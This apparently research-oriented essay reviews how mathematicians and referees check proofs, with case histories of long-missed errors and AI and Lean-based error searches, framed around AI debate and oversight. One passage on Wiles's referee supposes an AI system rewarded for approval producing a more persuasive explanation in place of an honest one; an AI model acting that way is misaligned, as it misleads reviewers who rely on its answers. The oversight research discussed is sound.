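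That claim is true, but the method is risky. The false claim that $n^2+n+41$ is always prime passes every test from $n=0$ to $n=39$. Weber suggests that his readers may have wanted only enough confidence to carry on reading. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue more generally that some mathematicians are sometimes highly convinced by examples or authority, and sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

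The hardest case in Weber's experiment was a valid proof about odd perfect numbers from the *American Mathematical Monthly*. A perfect number, such as 6, equals the sum of its smaller divisors, so all its divisors add up to twice the number. Part of the proof shows that a perfect number can't leave remainder 3 on division by 4. The divisors of any number with that remainder pair off, and each pair adds up to a multiple of 4. For 15, the pairs are 1 + 15 and 3 + 5. The sum of all the divisors is therefore a multiple of 4. If the number were perfect, that sum would be twice the number, which can't be a multiple of 4 because the number is odd.

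Four of the eight professional mathematicians accepted the whole of this short proof. The other four got stuck on an assertion that was sound but that they could neither justify nor refute. Three of them gave no verdict, and the fourth called the proof "probably valid" but wanted more time. No reader in the experiment spent more than 20 minutes on one argument, and a specialist might have quickly determined whether the assertion was sound.

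### Missed errors or different standards?

Philosophers and education researchers had often written that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about which proofs are valid. The split verdicts could mean that some readers missed errors that others saw, or that everyone saw the same thing and disagreed about whether it mattered.

Weber's readers disagreed about whether to accept the student proof that omits a justification. The student goes from $n \cdot n = 3x$ straight to "3 divides $n$". The step is correct because 3 is prime, but the student doesn't mention that. All eight readers noticed the gap and knew how to fill it. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the student's course had already covered. One of the five reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the fact about primes, so the student had no right to use it.

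The integral argument, which split Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians six to six, is harder to classify. For every $k$ except $-1$, the integral of $x^k$ is

$$\frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1}$$

plus a constant. The argument lets $k$ approach $-1$ and shows that this fraction approaches $\ln x$. At $x=2$ and $k=-0.99$, for example, the fraction is 0.6956, and $\ln 2$ is 0.6931. The argument then concludes that the integral of $1/x$ is $\ln x$ plus a constant. One mathematician who discussed her verdict pointed out that people usually define the logarithm as this very integral, so she couldn't tell what the author was taking for granted. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". The argument also takes for granted that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which needs a reason. Two of these twelve mathematicians picked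 at random would have given opposite verdicts 55% of the time.

Inglis and Alcock proposed a way to tell the explanations apart. If some mathematicians had missed an error, talking to someone who had seen it should quickly produce agreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, as one would expect if they had spotted a definite problem. But mathematicians who had accepted the argument usually kept to their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which also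 suggests that standards differ between fields.

Mathematicians also evaluate identical arguments differently depending on who they think wrote them. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports this result for nine mathematicians, who read six arguments that the researchers attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. In Weber's interviews, six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they were more inclined to assume that a dubious assertion was wrong if a student had written it.

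Different standards therefore explain much of the disagreement over these short proofs. However, *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they knew that colleagues might not share their view.

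If a critic flags a step that is false, such as step 3 in the argument about primes, almost any mathematician should agree, but if the step only lacks a justification, the verdict may depend on who the judge is and who the judge thinks wrote the proof. Some of this variation is avoidable. Several of Weber's readers struggled with the student's proof only because they didn't know which results the class could use, and with a list of those results they would have had little left to decide.

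### What mathematicians say about their reading

Evidence about longer proofs comes mostly from asking mathematicians how they read, so it depends on how accurate their answers are. In a survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that when they read a proof in a respected journal, they often skim it for its overall structure before going through it line by line.

Inglis and Alcock's eye tracking did not show mathematicians skimming a proof first. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, whereas a skimmer would have reached it much sooner. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scans a proof first, but her eye movements didn't match her description.

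The recordings did show a lot of movement between neighbouring lines. The mathematicians moved from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates. On the argument about primes, they went back to the previous line and forward again most often when the new line needed a justification. The undergraduates did this less and spent a larger share of their time on formulas. Both groups took about the same time overall, so the mathematicians apparently spent theirs looking for the reasons that connect one line to the next.

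Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that the mathematicians had often skimmed. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that the reanalysis rested on an invalid assumption. A fairer objection was that the proofs were too short to need skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of their own choice, 4 to 53 pages long. None of the ten turned their attention to the last third of the paper within the first third of their reading time, which was the study's criterion for skimming.

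The 2018 readers were preparing to summarise a paper rather than check it. Inglis and Alcock also concede that the readers' whole session, which lasted up to about an hour, might be what mathematicians mean by a skim. Still, the gap between 92% and none out of ten is a reason for some caution about how mathematicians describe their own checking.

### How referees check long papers

Studies of short proofs reveal little about how readers search for a flaw. A reader can look at every line of a nine-line proof several times in a few minutes, so the results mostly show what happens once the reader is looking at the flawed step. They don't show how often a reader of a 50-page paper would look closely at that step. Short proofs also don't require readers to remember a condition from page 4 when it matters on page 37, or to decide whether to trust a result from another paper.

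Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, describe a reader's confidence in a proof as the product of their confidence in each step. When there are many steps, that product becomes very small even if the reader is nearly sure of each one. Yet mathematicians come to trust long proofs, so they must be relying on something besides the individual steps.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine successful research mathematicians about how they check proofs. One said he doesn't always check how each step follows from the last, even as a referee, because he doesn't have time. He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would need to show, then finds the main idea and sees whether it works. If it does, he expects the details to work too. Another assumes that any proof in a journal is correct and reads it for the ideas.

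*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) gives the fullest account of refereeing. Greiffenhagen conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and collected 100 technical referee reports along with shorter opinions and emails. The editors, who mostly spoke about highly ranked journals, said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours on one, and that most papers have only one referee who checks correctness. At ten minutes a step, a referee could check 54 steps in nine hours.

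Many of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed said they first work out the structure of a paper's argument, then go to the places where they expect difficulty, rather than reading line by line. One said that with a famous problem he might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because he has thought about the problem himself and knows where "the action has to be". Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods behind it or writing that suddenly becomes less careful.

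Mathematicians pass over parts of a proof that look plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and found it excellent, then "simply believed" the second part. Trust in the author also affects how closely referees check. Referees told Greiffenhagen that they check an established mathematician's work less closely when it falls within that mathematician's speciality and more closely when it moves into a new area.

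Smaller studies that Greiffenhagen summarises had similar findings. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors in 2010. Only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof, and about half thought referees did this checking well. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) followed up their interviews with a survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. The 54 who described their refereeing differed in whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees typically compare results with what they already know and closely examine only those that look surprising or suspicious.

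Most of this evidence is self-reported, so mathematicians' exact habits may differ from their descriptions. But they have little reason to exaggerate how much they skip, and some referees openly admitted skipping parts in the reports Greiffenhagen collected. One wrote that he or she had not checked everything in detail but was comfortable with the overall structure.

#### Gaps and unresolved doubts

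When referees find a problem, it is more often a gap than an error. Greiffenhagen gives no rates, but his editors said that mistakes serious enough to destroy a result rarely come up in refereeing. More commonly, a referee writes that they can't follow a step. The author then supplies more detail, which usually resolves the problem. Sometimes the author can't fill the gap and withdraws the paper.

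A referee who reports a gap is therefore asking for a reason, often without knowing whether a good one exists. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection returned to a proof in the second round and wrote, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" The original objection was a false alarm, and it led to another exchange between the author and the referee.

Mathematicians sometimes doubt a proof without being able to identify a faulty step. An editor Greiffenhagen interviewed couldn't get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake. Another interviewee had spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they didn't believe the proof but couldn't say what was wrong with it. These experts had either detected an error without locating it or doubted a correct paper, and they couldn't tell which. The honest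 debaters in Barnes and Christiano's work on obfuscated arguments couldn't locate the error either, but they knew the conclusion was false.

### A flaw in an unsuspicious place

Reading selectively makes sense when authors are honest. If mistakes tend to occur where the mathematics is difficult or new, referees are right to spend their time there. Mistakes in routine parts also tend to be repairable. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite an estimate that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most of the theorems are true. The estimate comes from a journal editor's half-joking remark, so it deserves little weight. But it fits the way referees describe their work, because someone who checks whether the main idea could work will often be right that the theorem is true but miss errors in the proof.

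The same habits make a flaw harder to find when it is in a place that looks routine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a referee reads 50 steps of a 1,000-step proof closely and skims the rest. He recognises 80% of the flaws in the steps he reads closely and 5% of those in the steps he skims. If 60% of honest mistakes fall among the 50 steps he chooses, he catches half of all honest mistakes. If the flaw is always in the part he skims, he catches it 5% of the time. Choosing the 50 steps at random would raise that to about 9%, and the author couldn't lower it by moving the flaw. But that gain is small, and the referee would catch far fewer honest mistakes.

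Greiffenhagen's editors pointed out that an honest author's mistakes are ones the author didn't see, often in the parts that seemed too obvious to explain. A referee with the same training may find the same parts obvious. Mathematicians say that such mistakes are usually found later, when somebody tries to use the result, and that the author is often the one who finds them. If nobody uses the result, the mistakes may never be found.

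A pointer to the right step would help most where nothing looks suspicious, because the referee would otherwise skim that step. In the invented example, it raises the chance of catching the flaw from 5% to 80%. It would not have helped the four mathematicians who got stuck on the proof about perfect numbers, since they were already looking at the step they couldn't settle. They needed more time, more knowledge of number theory, or an author who could explain why the step was true.

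## Case histories: published proofs whose errors referees missed

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published an eight-page proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong, and it stood for eleven years. In outline:

1. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Leave it blank and colour the rest of the map with four colours.
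2. If the blank country's neighbours use only three colours, give it the fourth.
3. If they use all four, free one with a swap. Start from a red neighbour, say, follow the chain of touching red and yellow countries that leads from it, and exchange the two colours along the chain. The map is still coloured correctly, and that neighbour is now yellow.
4. If two of five neighbours are red, make two swaps. Exchange red and yellow along a chain from one of them, and red and blue along a chain from the other. Red is now free.

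Each swap in step 4 is safe by itself, but doing both can turn a yellow country and the blue country next to it both red. Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which this happens. A reviewer who checked each swap separately would have correctly approved both and missed the error.

Kempe's proof may not have had a referee. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that editors treated referee reports as optional for most of the nineteenth century. But some errors in refereed proofs have since gone unnoticed for much longer than Kempe's.

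### Old errors in short and long papers

In 1970 Noel Baker, a pioneer in the study of iterated functions, published a three-page paper on regions that a function of a complex number maps onto themselves and that contain every point the function sends into them. He argued that a function such as $e^z$, which is defined everywhere but isn't a polynomial, has at most one such region, apart from trivial cases. In the key step, he assumed that for any two separate regions without holes, the set of points the function sends into at least one of them must fall into several pieces.

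Julien Duval noticed a flaw in Baker's argument about 48 years later. Lasse Rempe and Dave Sixsmith then showed that the flawed step is false even for $e^z+z$, as Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues describe in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*. Baker's method can't be repaired, and in 2024 nobody knew whether his theorem was true.

Henri Dulac's 1923 memoir on limit cycles is 144 pages long, but a calculus student can understand its flawed step. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths spiral towards or away from. Dulac wanted to show that a system of polynomial equations in the plane has only finitely many limit cycles. He compared where a path starts, at distance $x$ from a loop, with where it is after one trip round, and wrote the difference as a series in $x$. If every term of the series was zero, he took the difference itself to be zero. But the function $e^{-1/x}$ is positive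 for every positive $x$, even though every term of its series at $x = 0$ is zero. Yulij Ilyashenko pointed out the gap in the early 1980s, almost 60 years after publication. He and Jean Écalle each published a much longer proof about ten years later.

In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that people who build on a paper will find any significant error in the parts they care about, so an error that lasts for decades must be in a part that nobody cared about.

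In 1961, Jan-Erik Roos published a three-page note with a theorem giving a condition under which a certain obstruction to taking limits disappears. Many people used the theorem before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002. Roos then showed that the theorem holds with one extra assumption, which is true in most of the settings where people had applied it.

Baker's paper is evidence against Aaronson's explanation. Bayer and colleagues describe several later papers, some 35 years old, whose main results became open questions again. Other mathematicians had adapted and generalised Baker's flawed method, so they must have studied the argument closely. Reusing a proof is therefore an unreliable check on it, perhaps because people who want to use a method look for what it can do rather than for errors.

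### Trusted authors

Vladimir Voevodsky wrote a paper on the foundations of his field in the early 1990s. Several groups studied it in seminars and built on it from 1993 onwards, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while lecturing on the paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. A weaker lemma was enough to replace the false one.

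He concluded from this that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct (quoted in Bernstein, *Proof errors*). Referees told Greiffenhagen much the same about their own habits.

Lectures also exposed a missing step in Aaronson's proof of a lemma about quantum measurements, which he had used in about half a dozen papers. Sasha Razborov and others in his audience spotted the gap. Aaronson had idly wondered why other people's proofs of the lemma were twice as long as his. A visiting student, Lijie Chen, found a different mistake in a 2010 paper, where Aaronson had replaced an average of ratios with a ratio of averages. For the fractions 1/2 and 3/1, the average of the ratios is 1.75, but the average numerator divided by the average denominator is 1.33. Nobody noticed the substitution for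 about six years, though almost anyone with some training in probability could judge it once it was pointed out.

### Counterexamples that do not identify the step

Another of Voevodsky's errors shows that a counterexample may not settle a dispute over a proof when the faulty step hasn't been found. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in an 18-page paper. Carlos Simpson constructed a counterexample in 1998 but didn't identify the step that failed. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and decided that it didn't apply. Without a faulty step to examine, other mathematicians couldn't easily tell whether the mistake was in the theorem or the counterexample. Voevodsky remained sure he was right until 2013.

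Gaoyong Zhang reacted much faster to a counterexample. In the early 1990s he published a proof in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, that the four-dimensional cube isn't an "intersection body". An intersection body is a shape whose extent in each direction equals the size of a slice through some other body. In 1997 Alexander Koldobsky showed that such a body exists for the cube. Zhang then proved the opposite of his earlier result, and the *Annals* published that too.

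In 2004, Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that became an international standard. Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof in 2018 and presented practical attacks that disproved its security claim.

Duchin, in *Failure Modes for Proofs*, suggests that mathematicians discover false theorems much more often through counterexamples and awkward consequences than by locating the mistake. She offers examples rather than a count. A plausible reason is that a mathematician who has a counterexample doesn't need to read the proof. In one of her examples, Denis Osin told another author that her theorem couldn't be right because it conflicted with examples of his.

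### A correction that contained two new gaps

The history of the stable Adams conjecture, a statement in topology, includes both a referee's success and a failure of refereeing. Bhattacharya and Kitchloo (2025), in *The stable Adams conjecture and higher associative structures on Moore spectra*, set out the sequence in a retraction notice:

1. Eric Friedlander published a 42-page paper in 1980 that claimed a version of the conjecture.
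2. Bhattacharya and Kitchloo relied on that paper in a manuscript of their own. Shortly after they submitted it, a referee pointed out that the version in Friedlander's paper was false.
3. They wrote a new proof of a related version, and the *Annals* published the revised paper in 2022, at 46 pages.
4. Friedlander, who was by then correcting his own paper, found two gaps in theirs.
5. The *Annals* retracted the paper in 2025.

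The first gap came from Friedlander's original paper. The proof needs a map that combines a sphere of dimension $2i$ with one of dimension $2j$ to make a sphere of dimension $2i+2j$. Friedlander described such a map in 1980, but his description doesn't define one. Everyone overlooked this for about 44 years. Bhattacharya and Kitchloo introduced the second gap themselves. They reversed an equivalence as though this could be done consistently for all the objects at once. Later steps required that consistency, but it is impossible. They have posted a correction that uses an alternative argument outlined in the retracted paper.

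The referee's objection was right and important, but correcting the error required new mathematics, which had errors of its own. If an AI system repaired an argument after a successful objection, its reviewers would likewise have to check the repair as carefully as the original.

### How long the errors lasted

The table gives the length of each proof and the time from publication, or first circulation, until somebody exposed the error.

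| Proof | Pages | Years | What exposed the error | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colours (1879) | 8 | 11 | Map on which the method fails | True |
| Dulac, limit cycles (1923) | 144 | Almost 60 | A reader | New proofs published |
| Roos, limits (1961) | 3 | 41 | Counterexample to the theorem | False without an extra assumption |
| Baker, invariant regions (1970) | 3 | About 48 | A reader | Open in 2024 |
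| Friedlander, combining spheres (1980) | 42 | About 44 | The author, correcting his paper | Repaired with a new definition |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991) | 18 | 7 | Counterexample to the theorem | False |
| Voevodsky, key lemma (1993) | 51 | About 7 | The author, while lecturing | False, but a weaker lemma was enough |
| Zhang, four-dimensional cube (early 1990s) | 16 | At most 5 | Counterexample to the theorem | False |
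| Rogaway, OCB2 (2004) | 16 | 14 | Error found, with attacks | False |
| Aaronson, ratio of averages (2010) | 10 | About 6 | A visiting student | Main results proved another way |
| Bhattacharya and Kitchloo (2022) | 46 | About 2 | Author of the earlier paper | Correction awaiting review |

In these cases, the length of a paper does not reliably predict how long its error went unnoticed. Two of the three longest-lived errors after Dulac's were in three-page papers, which a reader could have gone through line by line in an afternoon. A short proof can still be hard, and its author may leave more for the reader to fill in.

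In 2007, Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem that the *Annals* had published in 1999, saying he didn't know whether it was true. Retraction Watch's *Author “shocked” after top math journal retracts paper* reports that the *Annals* withdrew a 2001 paper by Jing-Song Huang after 16 years. Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a 2005 theorem after 4 years, and Biss retracted a 2002 paper of his own after 15. According to Duchin, other mathematicians had cited Biss's work 30 times before news of a fatal error began to spread.

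The histories rarely show whether a referee read the flawed step and accepted it or never looked at it closely. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. If Nathanson is right, many of these errors are evidence of how little people check, and provide little evidence about the chance $d$ of recognising a flaw when looking straight at it.

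Most of the flaws were much easier to explain than to find. In under two pages, Bhattacharya and Kitchloo's notice describes two errors, one of which specialists had missed for four decades. This is some evidence that a human can judge a step once a guide has found it. But the people who confirmed these errors were usually the authors or other specialists, and nobody recorded how many correct steps they had wrongly suspected.

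### The referee who kept asking questions

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Nautilus' *How Math’s Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the editor of *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided Wiles's 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months going through every logical step of his part with a colleague, Luc Illusie. When they couldn't follow something, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent an explanation or a fix.

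In late August one of Wiles's explanations didn't satisfy them. Wiles looked again and found a gap in a calculation meant to limit the size of a certain algebraic object. He first thought it would be easy to repair, but it took him until September 1994, with help from Richard Taylor and an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. The *Annals* published the finished proof in May 1995, in two papers that ran to 130 pages with their accompanying discussions. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an Anthropic model has since formalised a complete proof based on the Wiles–Taylor argument.

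Katz asked for a reason at each step he couldn't follow, though he started with no counterexample and no suspicion that the theorem was false. Most of his questions had good answers. The method depended on an author who answered honestly and rechecked his work when an answer was unconvincing. An AI system rewarded for winning approval might instead produce a more persuasive explanation.

If Katz and Illusie worked full time for those two months, together they spent about 640 hours on one part of a manuscript, while Greiffenhagen's editors gave a figure of eight to ten hours for a whole paper. Very few papers get that much attention, and Fukui treats the episode as refereeing at its best under exceptional circumstances.

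### A disputed step: Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture is, roughly, that when whole numbers with no common factor satisfy $a+b=c$, $c$ is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers in which he claimed to prove it. The published versions fill 719 pages and rely on a large amount of his earlier work.

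For several years, many outside experts couldn't tell which parts of the argument they needed to check. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then published an objection to one passage in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. They thought no small change could save the proof.

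Corollary 3.12 is an inequality between two quantities, and the dispute is about how to compare them. Scholze and Stix reduced the objects involved to copies of the real number line and traced the connections between the copies. Suppose a traveller changes pounds into yen by two different routes. If the exchange rates are consistent, both routes give the same amount. Scholze and Stix found that one route multiplied a quantity by 1 and the other by

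$$\frac{1^2+2^2+\cdots+m^2}{m}$$

where $m$ is a whole number fixed earlier in the theory. For $m=10$ the factor is 38.5. An inequality that allowed for a factor of this size would be too weak to prove the abc conjecture.

Mochizuki answered that they had treated objects that are distinct in his theory as identical. In 2021 his institute's journal, of which he is chief editor, published the papers after a special committee that excluded him approved them. Fukui reported in November 2026 that the mathematical community still hadn't accepted the proof.

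#### The state of the dispute in 2026

The most detailed independent examination comes from Project LANA, a group of just over ten people who aim to test the theory in Lean. Its five core members include Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 discussions, and several experts in formalisation. The group held four meetings of about a week each in 2025, but couldn't state precisely what it didn't understand until a fifth meeting in February 2026.

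The LANA Project's *Project LANA Interim Report on IUT Theory* (2026), dated July, reduces the problem to one equation:

$$\eta^{q}=\eta^{\mathrm{anab}}_{S}$$

Each side of the equation matches one copy of the real line with another. The left side comes directly from the original object, and the right side comes from Mochizuki's long reconstruction procedure, which involves a choice $S$. The group believes that Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture, would follow if some choice of $S$ made the two sides equal. It has no proof that such a choice exists, but says the equation is "not manifestly false".

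The LANA members agree with Scholze and Stix about where the difficulty is. They also agree that the two routes give different results and that correcting for the difference would make the inequality useless. But Mochizuki's argument, as they understand it, doesn't depend on comparing those routes, so the discrepancy alone doesn't show that the proof fails. They haven't decided whether the missing part can be supplied. Many of them think the original papers contain no proof that could be formalised, but the group couldn't fully agree even on this.

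Mochizuki continues to defend the argument. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) treats the criticisms as misunderstandings, and his *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents outline Lean code for the disputed passage. The LANA members welcomed his side's code but found that it left many parts as black boxes and wasn't a complete formal proof. Kirti Joshi takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), arguing that Mochizuki's work doesn't provide a way to exhibit the distinct structures it needs, but that Joshi's own broader theory does.

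Eight years after Scholze and Stix identified the passage, experts can point to a single equation but still can't judge it. Heawood's objection to Kempe included a map that anyone could check, whereas judging the LANA equation requires understanding definitions spread over hundreds of pages. The two sides also disagree about which simplifications of those definitions are harmless. In a debate, the outcome could depend on which earlier statements the judge is shown.

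### How common are serious errors?

Case histories can't provide an error rate. They leave out undetected errors, and they favour famous theorems because people write about those. Wrong proofs of true theorems are especially likely to be missing, since no counterexample to the theorem can expose them.

The delay in finding errors also makes recent work look better than it is. Suppose each wrong theorem has a 2% chance of being exposed each year. Mathematicians would have found only 18% of them after ten years and 64% after fifty. A list compiled today would contain many more errors from the 1970s than from the 2010s, even if authors had made them equally often. Bernstein complains that Wikipedia's list of flawed proofs makes recent work look better in this way. His own list includes newer discoveries, such as the company Axiom Math's October 2026 counterexamples to more than 30 published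 claims about the classification of finite simple groups.

Some well-known figures for errors in published mathematics are jokes that aren't based on a count. These include the journal editor's quip that half of published proofs contain errors and a line that Duchin quotes Grigory Margulis as liking to say, "Every published paper is wrong."

Leslie Lamport writes in Bayer and colleagues' article that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. According to Bernstein, the figure comes from 51 reviews that George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews* and showed to Lamport. Lamport judged that Bergman had found an error in 17 of the papers, exactly a third. He counted any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author had believed, so the count includes errors that were easy to fix. The papers were also the ones that happened to reach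 one unusually careful reviewer. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

At the low end, Aaronson guesses that authors have to withdraw at most one of the roughly 80 papers accepted at a leading conference in theoretical computer science, or about 1%. But this counts only papers with errors that someone has found and that can't be fixed.

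#### Searches with AI

With AI systems, researchers can now check many papers in the same way. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes one such check, done for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from preprints and look for explicit counterexamples, then had the counterexamples verified and classified by severity.

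| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

Two of the later papers had major errors, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that AI may find it harder to spot errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If so, the real improvement is smaller than it appears.

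In the earlier group, major and minor errors together come to 36%, close to Lamport's figure of one third. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Lamport counted mistakes in the proofs of reviewed papers, while the MathArena search covered preprints and could only find theorems that are false as stated. The search would have missed the error in Kempe's paper, because the four color theorem is true.

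Other AI searches give figures in a similar range:

- Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field, across more than 65,000 papers. The errors include seven by Euler. Any false alarms by the AI would make these rates too high.
- Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, checked a few dozen published papers with AI. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time.
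- *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) found that 7 of 50 theorems were false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

The most useful of these estimates is a rate of about 6% for serious errors in recent preprints, though it leaves out wrong proofs of true theorems. At that rate, a judge with the same guide and false-alarm rate as in the earlier example would be right in 38% of his rejections. At the later rate of about 1.5%, he would be right in 13%.

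## Formalisation: errors that proof assistants found in accepted proofs

Formalising Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem would expose an error that a search for counterexamples to the theorem misses. At step 4, the formaliser would have to prove that the map is still correctly coloured after both swaps, which is impossible because it is false for Heawood's map.

A proof assistant doesn't let users skip a condition. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, Euclid's lemma about a prime p that divides ab takes a proof that p is prime as an input. A user who leaves that proof out gets an error at that line. A user who can't yet justify a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will list the gap among the theorem's dependencies. A small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs, and bugs there shouldn't let a false theorem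 through as long as the kernel catches every bad step.

Formalisation comes closest to a full check of what referees passed, because it checks routine steps as strictly as difficult ones. But an error message doesn't show that a step is false, since the formaliser may not know why it holds. A finished formalisation doesn't show that the published proof was right either, because the formaliser may have proved the theorem another way. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of that formal proof with the papers it is based on. He established no mathematical error in the papers. But some of the formal lemmas cover only Frey curves, the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce. If a more general lemma in one of the papers failed for some other curve, the formal proof wouldn't have exposed it.

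### A false theorem about the Higgs field

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, describes an error that he wasn't looking for. He wanted to add standard results to a Lean library for physics and started with *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (2006) because he thought it would be easy to formalise and was probably correct. Physicists cite the paper widely, and he knew of nothing in the literature to suggest that its main theorem was wrong.

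The paper studies an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics with a second set of Higgs fields. The theorem is about when the model's potential, a formula for the energy of those fields, is stable. Stable means that the potential has a floor, a fixed number that it never falls below. Each state of the fields has a size $K>0$ and a direction $k$, which is a list of three numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. The potential is

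$$V = K\,J_2(k) + K^2 J_4(k)$$

where $J_2$ and $J_4$ depend only on the direction. The paper's condition for stability amounts to this argument:

1. Fix a direction. If $J_4$ is positive, the $K^2$ term dominates when $K$ is large, so $V$ has a floor.
2. If $J_4$ is zero, $V$ is just $K$ times $J_2$, which has a floor as long as $J_2$ isn't negative.
3. If every direction meets one of these conditions, $V$ has a floor in every direction.
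4. $V$ is therefore stable.

Step 4 is false, because the floors in different directions can get lower without limit. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, $J_2 = k_2$ and $J_4 = (1-k_1)^2$. In the direction $(\cos\theta, -\sin\theta, 0)$, the lowest value of $V$ is $-J_2^2/4J_4$, which works out as follows:

| Angle $\theta$ | Lowest value of $V$ in that direction |
|---|---|
| 60° | −0.75 |
| 10° | −33 |
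| 1° | −3,283 |
| 0.1° | About −328,000 |
| 0° | 0 |

At exactly 0°, $J_2$ and $J_4$ are both zero, so that direction meets the second condition. Every direction passes the paper's test, yet no single number is a floor for all of them. Tooby-Smith's replacement condition asks for one number $c$ that works everywhere. $J_4$ must never be negative, and wherever $J_2$ is negative,

$$J_2^2 \le 4c\,J_4$$

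The error had gone unnoticed for 20 years, but a reader with a calculator can confirm it in a few minutes. Tooby-Smith expects it to have little effect on later work. The error matters only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists leave out the $J_2$ term when they study stability. The online version of the 2006 paper now cites his article.

He believes this is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found through formalisation. However, an earlier formalisation had exposed an error in *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies*, a 1999 physics paper.

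### Errors that left the theorem standing

In 2023 Terence Tao found a bug in a recent paper of his own while he was formalising it in Lean. One step used the fraction

$$\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

whose denominator is zero when $n=3$ and $k=2$. The problem affected only a small case, and he could fix it easily. Any judge could confirm the error by putting in the two numbers.

While working in the proof assistant Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur on hyperbolic geometry. The paper gave a bound on how far certain paths can stray from the shortest route. Its main theorem was right, and in 2019 Gouëzel and Shchur published a corrected proof, which Gouëzel formalised.

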